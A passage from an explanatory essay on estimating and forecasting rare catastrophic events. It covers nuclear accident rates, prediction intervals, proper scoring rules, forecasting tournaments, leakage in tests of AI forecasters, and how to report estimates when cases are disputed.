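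If the EPR's figure is right, the chance of an accident in the first 1,000 reactor-years is only 0.07%, so one accident in that time would be strong evidence against it. Operating experience could hardly confirm the figure, though, because confirming it with 95% confidence would take 4.2 million reactor-years without an accident, by the rule of three.

People often praise national safety records for passing much easier tests. In 2011, India's prime minister called the record of the country's reactors "impeccable" after 335 reactor-years. Raju calculates that even India's later total of 394 reactor-years is weak evidence of safety. If Indian reactors had an accident once every 1,000 reactor-years on average, nearly four times the average rate in Rose and Sweeting's record, they would still have a 67% chance of running for 394 reactor-years without one.

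### Predicting the next accidents

Rose and Sweeting forecast 2.99 core melts for 443 reactors over 25 years. Their 95% interval, 0.82 to 7.7, is for the expected number of melts. Testing the forecast against future accidents requires a *prediction interval* for the number that will happen.

To find it, the analyst averages the Poisson probabilities over all the plausible rates. With the Jeffreys prior, four accidents in 14,766 reactor-years give a gamma distribution with a shape of 4.5. The forecast period contains 443 × 25 = 11,075 reactor-years, so the probability of no accidents is

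P(0) = (14,766 / 25,841)^4.5 = 0.081

where 25,841 is the past and future exposure added together. The probabilities of higher counts follow one from another:

P(n + 1) = P(n) × (n + 4.5)/(n + 1) × 11,075/25,841

The forecast probability is 16% for one accident, 18% for two and 17% for three. The probability of ten or more is 2.1%, so the 95% prediction interval runs from 0 to 9. If the rate were known to be exactly 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, the interval would be 0 to 7. The variance of the forecast is 5.9, of which 3.4 comes from chance and 2.5 from not knowing the rate.

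Another method needs no prior. If the rate is constant, each accident in the combined period has a 43% chance of falling in the future part, whatever the rate is. The prediction interval includes every future count that would not make the split between past and future too lopsided. With 2.5% allowed for error on each side, the interval is 0 to 10 accidents.

The World Nuclear Association's current page puts total experience above 20,000 reactor-years and lists no major accident after Fukushima. That implies at least 5,200 reactor-years without a core melt since the end of 2011. The probability of this was about 26% under the forecast, so the record is consistent with it so far. Under the Reactor Safety Study's rate, the probability would have been 77%. The record since 2011 is therefore about three times as likely under the older estimate, but this is much weaker than the evidence against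 that estimate from the worldwide record before 2012.

### Telling 1% from 2%

Suppose two forecasters put the annual risk of a catastrophe at 1% and 2%, and one of them is right. Over 1,570 years, the first expects about 16 events and the second about 31. An analyst who sides with the second forecaster if there are 23 or more events, and with the first otherwise, will be wrong about 5% of the time, whichever forecaster is right. A shorter record would raise at least one of these error rates.

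The test needs a certain number of events, so smaller risks take longer to test. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 15,700 years, but these can be spread across different hazards. Watching 157 hazards for ten years provides 1,570 forecast-years, a tenth of that total, if the hazards are independent and the forecasters differ by the same amount on each.

### Scoring small probabilities

A *scoring rule* measures how well a forecast matched what happened. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Both are *proper*, which means forecasters get the best average score by reporting their true beliefs.

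The two rules treat errors about small probabilities very differently. If the true probability is p and the forecast is off by a small amount d, the average penalty is

Brier: d²

Logarithmic: about d² / (2p(1 − p))

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains that the Brier penalty for an error of a given size is the same at every true probability, while the logarithmic penalty grows as the true probability approaches 0 or 1. For an error of one percentage point, the Brier penalty is 0.0001 whether the true probability is 50% or 2%. The logarithmic penalty for the same error is roughly 13 times as large at 2% as at 50%.

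Suppose the true probability is 0.1%, and one forecaster gives 0.2% while another gives one in a million. Both are wrong by about a tenth of a percentage point, so the Brier score penalises them almost equally. The logarithmic score penalises the second about 19 times as heavily, because that forecast understates the danger a thousandfold. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) points out that the Brier score gives a better score to a forecast of zero than to any forecast more than twice the true probability.

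*The problem with the Brier score* concludes from a similar example that nobody should use the Brier score to choose between forecasts, but Serafini and colleagues think the choice depends on how dangerous overconfidence would be. Overconfidence about catastrophes is very dangerous, which favours the logarithmic score.

Changing the scoring rule does not add evidence. When each forecaster gives one constant probability, the comparison depends only on the number of events. Over the 1,570 years in the earlier example, the logarithmic score favours the 2% forecast if there are at least 23 events, and the Brier score favours it if there are at least 24.

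The difference matters more when a contest mixes common and rare events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the others gets an average Brier score of 0.125 (lower is better). One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but does moderately well on the others gets a better score, about 0.10.

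Paleka and colleagues show that if some outcomes are recorded wrongly, a forecaster can get a better logarithmic score by avoiding very small probabilities than by reporting the true ones. This matters for disputed cases. Suppose an event's true probability is 0.01%, but judges misclassify 1% of outcomes. They will then record the event about 1% of the time, so a forecast of 1% will get the best average score, even though it mostly reflects the judges' mistakes.

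MacKay describes a proper score, based on the Poisson distribution, for events such as earthquakes. A forecaster who gives probability q scores 1 − q, plus the natural logarithm of q, which is negative, if the event happens. Raising the forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the score by about 0.1 whether or not an earthquake happens, but reduces the extra penalty when one does from 13.8 to 2.3. The score therefore discourages forecasters from exaggerating the danger, and more strongly from dismissing it.

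### Testing a method on simulated records

When real events are too rare to test a method's coverage, an analyst can test it on records simulated from a known rate, including records that break the method's assumptions. If the expected count is 24 and events are independent, about 96% of the 95% Garwood intervals contain 24. If events always come in pairs, as when every accident damages two reactors, only about 85% do. The analyst can't learn from the simulation whether real accidents come in pairs.

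Simulation can reveal a bad test as well as a bad estimate. Earthquake scientists had ranked forecasts using a score in which forecasters in effect bet against each other. Serafini and colleagues checked this score on simulated earthquakes with known probabilities. In one example, the true probability of an earthquake in each of 10,000 cells was 0.1%. One forecaster gave that probability and another gave 0.033%. When each was scored separately against a third forecast of 0.5%, the score clearly favoured the wrong forecaster 33% of the time and the right one less than 0.01% of the time.

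The Brier and logarithmic scores did not have this bias, but comparisons using them were usually inconclusive. Serafini and colleagues preferred one forecaster only if a 95% interval for the difference in scores excluded zero. The first forecaster could meet this standard only if more than 12 earthquakes occurred, which had only about a 21% chance. Even 10,000 forecasts were usually too few to establish a threefold difference.

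### Pooling forecasts across hazards

Orlitsky's forecasts of terrorist attacks were testable because they covered some 12,000 cities. According to the National Academies' account, they used a formula that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking German codes. In its simplest form, the formula divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. If 50 of 1,000 attacks were in cities attacked only once, the estimated chance that the next attack hits a new city is about 5%. David Aldous, who helped plan the workshop, objected that such methods ignore structure in the data, including differences between cities.

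The same problem affects tests of calibration. Suppose half of 157 hazards have no risk at all and the other half have an annual risk of 2%. A forecaster who gives every hazard 1% will look perfectly calibrated even though every estimate is wrong.

A better forecaster can look less well calibrated than a worse one. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. One of the five favourites wins, which is 20% rather than 10%, so this forecaster looks badly calibrated. The second forecast nevertheless scores better on both scoring rules, with an average Brier score of 0.0085 instead of 0.0099 and a total logarithmic score of −3.2 instead of −5.6. Analysts should therefore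 report a proper score alongside calibration.

### Withholding past data

Another substitute is to make a forecast using only the data available in an earlier year, then compare it with what followed. Raju's figures give about 5,060 reactor-years of experience worldwide by 1989, and Rose and Sweeting's rule gives three core melt accidents in that time. With the Jeffreys prior, the forecast for the next 9,700 reactor-years, up to the end of 2011, is 6.7 accidents on average, with a 95% prediction interval of 1 to 17.

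Fukushima was the only accident that happened, so the forecast barely passes. Accidents may have become rarer, or the world may have been lucky. The test is also not fully independent, because Rose and Sweeting chose their rule after 2011, when they already knew that Fukushima would be in the record.

Hidden knowledge of this kind is a serious problem in tests of AI forecasters. Researchers often ask a language model about events that have already happened and try to keep later information from it. Paleka and colleagues found several ways for the answers to leak:

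- A question can reveal its own answer. If a test contains only questions with known outcomes, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can be in it before 2036 only if the answer is yes.
- Search engines can rank old pages using newer knowledge. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 still gave prominence to the city's virology institute.
- Models may know about events after their official cut-off date. One version of GPT-4o gave the date of a November 2023 meeting when told that its cut-off was that month, although its official cut-off was October.

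Questions written from news reports also make disasters look too common, a bias that is especially harmful for rare events. Newspapers report the disasters that happen and seldom mention those that do not, so a model that learned its probabilities from such questions would overestimate the risks.

### Forecasting tournaments on rare events

The largest forecasting tournament on catastrophic risks so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its 169 participants were a mix of experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyses the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes are now known.

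Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual participants did not beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. This is almost inevitable over a short period, because if an event has a 3% chance of happening before a question closes, a forecaster who gives it 0% will outscore one who gives it 3% on 97% of such questions. Each group's median forecast did better than individuals, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

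The participants' largest misses were about AI. AI systems achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, including this one, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. All four outcomes depended on how fast AI improved, so the misses are closer to one large miss than to four independent ones.

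These results are little help in deciding whose estimates of extinction risk to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks. The next group of questions will not have answers until 2030.

The way an organiser asks about a tiny probability can also change the answer. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written by the tournament's organisers, says that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but overestimate their probability when asked to think about them. A tournament that asks about extinction may therefore produce higher estimates than the ones its participants would otherwise act on.

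The system described in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) searches the news, reconciles several forecasts of the same event and then statistically adjusts the result for known biases of language models. An adjustment that works for common events may be wrong for rare ones. Suppose past questions show that a system's forecasts are too close to 50%, and that multiplying the logarithm of the odds by 1.5 corrects them. This lowers a forecast of 30% to 22%, but it lowers 1% to 0.1%. If that tenfold reduction is wrong, the past questions may have included too few rare events to reveal the error.

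The same difficulty arises in weather forecasting, even with much more data. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) found that leading models of British wind speeds were not calibrated for extreme winds. Training the models with a different objective improved their forecasts of extremes but made their calibration for ordinary winds somewhat worse.

Other researchers estimate how often a language model itself will produce a given harmful output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. At one in a billion, researchers would have to generate about ten billion outputs to see ten cases. The paper instead breaks the event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities, much as nuclear engineers do with precursors. It also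 introduces a family of proper scores designed for probabilities this small.

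## Reporting an estimate with disputed cases

Readers can rarely check an estimated rate against new events, so they have to judge it from what the analyst tells them. If some cases are disputed, readers need to know how much of the uncertainty comes from chance and how much comes from deciding which cases to count.

Suppose the earlier record of 24 agreed and 12 disputed cases lists one country's chemical plant explosions from 1926 to 2025 that killed at least ten people. Seven of the disputed explosions happened at military plants, three have uncertain death tolls, and two started when an explosion at a neighbouring plant spread. The narrow rule excludes all 12, and the broad rule includes them.

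### Four ways to report one record

| Format | Explosions per century |
| --- | --- |
| One interval from one definition | 24 (15 to 36) |
| An interval for each definition | Narrow: 24 (15 to 36). Broad: 36 (25 to 50) |
| Outer bounds | 15 to 50 |
| Weighted average, half the weight on each rule | 30 (17 to 47) |

A single interval shows the uncertainty due to chance, but not that another analyst might have counted 36 cases. It suits someone whose purpose already determines which cases count, such as an insurer whose policies exclude military plants.

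Reporting a single interval can lead to what the economist Charles Manski, in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, calls "dueling certitudes". One analyst publishes 24, another publishes 36, and each writes as if the definition were settled. In *Communicating uncertainty in policy analysis*, Manski (2019) complains that exact predictions are routine in policy work even though they often rest on limited data and unsupported assumptions. A confidence interval only partly answers this complaint, because it is calculated as if the count were certain.

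Siu and colleagues cite the committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on reactor safety, which wanted realistic estimates, with any margin of safety added at the decision. The committee warned that if the analyst makes a cautious estimate and the regulator then makes a cautious decision, nobody knows how much caution the result contains. An analyst who chooses the broad rule just to be safe can create this problem.

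Reporting an interval for each definition separates two sources of uncertainty. The width of each interval comes from chance, and the difference between the estimates, 24 and 36, comes from which cases are counted. Readers can use the definition that suits their purpose. This format doesn't settle which definition is better, and it becomes unwieldy when there are many disputes.

Siu and colleagues published a table of this kind after Fukushima, with seven estimates of the core damage rate from five analyses. Its notes give the events and reactor-years behind most of the estimates, so readers can see that the analysts counted different accidents. But the table includes an interval for only one estimate, Kaiser's. The accompanying summary gives a range of about 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, from the estimate for inland American plants to the estimate for reactors of the same general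 types as Fukushima's. Readers could easily mistake this range for the uncertainty in one rate.

Outer bounds suit a committee that has to be prepared whichever definition prevails, but readers can't see how much of the width comes from the disputes and how much from chance. The upper bound of 50 is about 3.2 times the lower bound of 15, the same ratio as in an interval based on 13 undisputed cases. Someone who sees only the bounds might reasonably decide to wait for more data, although more data would not settle the disputes. The analyst can prevent this by printing two ranges, 24 to 36 for uncertainty over which cases count and 15 to 50 for that uncertainty and chance together.

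A weighted average suits a budget that needs one figure. If the analyst shows the weights, a reader who disagrees with them can recalculate the average. Without the weights, an average of 30 looks like a count of 30 undisputed cases.

For a published estimate with many kinds of reader, the table with the two ranges below it is usually the best choice. An average can follow if someone needs one.

### A model statement

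A full statement for the explosions could read as follows.

From 1926 to 2025, 24 explosions at civilian chemical plants in this country clearly met the main rule of at least ten deaths within 30 days, which gives a national rate of 0.24 a year (95% interval 0.15 to 0.36). The analysts wrote the rule, which counts an explosion and any others it sets off as one case, before they compiled the list from the national accident register, insurers' files and newspapers. Another 12 cases are disputed. Adding only the seven explosions at military plants raises the rate to 0.31 (0.21 to 0.44). Adding only the three with death tolls between seven and 13, depending on the source, raises it to 0.27 (0.18 to 0.39), and adding only the two that followed an explosion at a neighbouring plant within the hour raises it to 0.26 (0.17 to 0.38). Adding all 12 gives 0.36 (0.25 to 0.50). Burial records or death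 certificates could settle the uncertain death tolls, and proof that the neighbouring plants exploded from separate faults would add those two cases under the main rule. No new fact would settle the military cases, but the rates that include them suit planners who cover military plants. The intervals assume that explosions are independent, that the rate stayed constant for the whole century and that the list is complete. If plants have become safer, the current rate is lower than these figures, and if the list is missing explosions from the early decades, the true average is higher.

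The last paragraph matters most when someone updates the estimate. A later researcher can learn from it which archive to visit, and that more than half of the disputed cases don't depend on research. The statement also rounds its rates to two digits. Siu and colleagues warn that people often publish engineering estimates of core damage with several digits, although the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude.

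### When the dispute need not be settled

Before spending time on disputed cases, an analyst should check whether they could change the decision. If every defensible count falls on the same side of the threshold for action, the decision can go ahead with the dispute unresolved.

Suppose a specialist burns unit would cost $4 million a year and reduce the losses from each explosion by $20 million. It is worth its cost if the expected rate is above 4/20, or 0.20 explosions a year. The agreed cases alone give 0.24, and adding disputed cases only raises the estimate, so the planners can build the unit without deciding which disputed cases count. The true rate could still be below 0.20, since the interval for the agreed cases extends down to 0.15, but settling the disputes would not remove that risk.

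If the unit costs $6 million a year instead, the threshold rises to 0.30, between the estimates from the narrow and broad rules. Of the disputed groups in the model statement, only the military cases determine whether the estimate exceeds this threshold. Without them, the count is at most 24 + 3 + 2 = 29, which puts the estimate below the threshold. With them, the count is at least 31, which puts it above. The planners can therefore ignore the uncertain death tolls and the neighbouring plants, and ask only whether the unit would treat casualties from military plants. If it would, those explosions belong in the count for this decision, regardless of how historians would classify them.

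The test also requires the decision-maker to say which number must cross the threshold. The four worldwide counts of reactor accidents discussed earlier, from three to eleven, give rates between 2.1 and 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. All are above the American goal of 10⁻⁴, so a regulator who compared point estimates with the goal would not need to choose between the counts. A regulator who acted only if the whole 95% interval was above the goal would have to choose, because the lower limit is 0.4 × 10⁻⁴ for three cases and 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ for eleven. For six cases, the result depends on how the three Fukushima meltdowns are treated. The lower limit is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ if they were independent, but about 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ after the earlier correction for reactors damaged together.

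The Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced the same choice in its guidelines, which apply to engineering estimates for particular plants. According to Siu and colleagues, its staff discussed requiring both the mean and a high percentile, such as the 90th, to meet a limit. They chose the mean alone, which is simple to compare and partly reflects the uncertainty because a long upper tail raises it. The commission also deliberately blurs the boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable results, so that no decision rests solely on a number being just over the line.

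A threshold may apply to only one definition. If the planners set theirs for ordinary explosions, and the broad rule adds milder ones, the average loss per explosion will be lower, so the threshold should be higher. Comparing the broad count with the old threshold would make action look more worthwhile than it is.

### Ranges and trust

Some analysts publish a single number because they fear that people will not trust an uncertain one. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 participants. In the first, people read a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure, others also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others saw the figure with a statement that there was "some uncertainty" and that it could be somewhat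 higher or lower.

On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 when it appeared alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal statement. Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. A fifth experiment, with 1,531 readers of a real *BBC News* article, gave the unemployment rate as 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number about as much as they did without the range.

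*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found the same result in a much larger sample of 10,519 people in 12 countries. The researchers told them that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding the range, 10% to 34%, lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven, and adding a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague statement measurably reduced trust in the source. In a second study, with British participants, a range had no significant effect on trust, even when the figure was a forecast of deaths in the coming week. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source, although most of the studies used fictitious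 communicators.

An analyst therefore risks little by printing "24 to 36" and should not write only that "the count is uncertain". But readers may barely notice how wide the range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the unemployment range, participants' sense of how uncertain the number was did not measurably change. It helps to explain the width in words, for example by adding that the upper figure is 50% higher than the lower.

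These experiments mostly concerned measurement and sampling error, and a dispute over what to count may be harder to present. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* examined 48 experiments and found that most of the harmful effects came from experiments that described uncertainty as disagreement among scientists. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) also found a negative effect of disagreement, but a small one (0.12 standard deviations). It is probably better to write "the count is 31 if it includes military plants" than "experts disagree about the count", and it is also more informative.

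Someone may later reclassify a disputed case, and there is some evidence that being open about uncertainty from the start helps later. In an experiment with 800 people, Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, had a fictitious health authority announce that a vaccine had no link to heart inflammation, then change that finding. The authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start. Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010), in *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, found that people who judged mock intelligence forecasts in hindsight tended to blame the forecasters less, and find them more credible, if they had given a range instead of a single probability.

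### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses separate scales for the probability of an outcome and the quality of the evidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines *likelihood* terms by probabilities, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. *Confidence* runs from very low to very high, and depends on the evidence and how far experts agree about it. It is not a probability, and neither is the intelligence agencies' "low confidence" about the origin of COVID-19.

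This separation is useful for the chemical plant record. The probability of at least one explosion in the next five years is 70% under the narrow rule and 83% under the broad one. An explosion is therefore "likely" under either rule, and the analyst can state separately how much confidence the old accident records deserve. The confidence scale works well for the three uncertain death tolls but not for the seven military cases, because the evidence for those is complete and people disagree only about whether to include them. For the military cases, the analyst should give a probability under each rule.

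Readers often misunderstand the IPCC's likelihood terms. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, describe earlier research in which people interpreted the terms differently depending on their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Specialists also mix up the likelihood and confidence scales. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed IPCC report authors, who gave wider probability ranges for a likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence", although under the guidance the confidence level should not affect the range. Printing the numbers next to the words, as in "likely (70% to 83%)", leaves less room for this mistake.

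### Picking the convenient end

The main objection to wide ranges is that people will choose the end they like. If the outer bounds are 15 and 50, a campaigner for stricter rules can quote 50 and a plant owner can quote 15. In two studies, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017, *Seeing What You Want to See*) found that people's motives and worldviews affected which values in an ambiguous range they thought most probable, even when they were good with numbers.

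*Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, reports that the effect weakened when researchers used a graph of the distribution to make the correct interpretation clear, and in one instance describes the effect as "eliminated". In related experiments, some people who saw only a range thought all its values were equally probable, and a few thought the extremes were the most probable. Both misreadings became less common when the range came with a best estimate and a confidence level.

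This remedy works for the part of a range that comes from chance. When the range comes from two different definitions, there may be no most probable value to show, so the analyst should label each end with its definition instead. Anyone who quotes 36 from the model statement is then also saying that military plants count, and an opponent can challenge that choice directly. Reporting a single number does not prevent selective quotation either. After Fukushima, anyone could cite Cochran's count of eleven accidents or Kaiser's count of three without mentioning the other.

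It is less clear whether admitting uncertainty drives opposing camps further apart. Van der Bles and colleagues found that people's attitudes to immigration did not change how they responded to uncertainty about migration figures. But in the 2025 experiments by Dries and colleagues, on vaccines and extreme weather, admitting uncertainty lowered trust among people who already agreed with the evidence and raised it among those who did not, with no sign of polarisation. These experiments used verbal statements and measured trust and belief, so they don't show which end of a numerical range people would quote.

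A decision-maker can also remove some of the temptation by announcing, before the analyst reports, which definition and which limit the decision will use.
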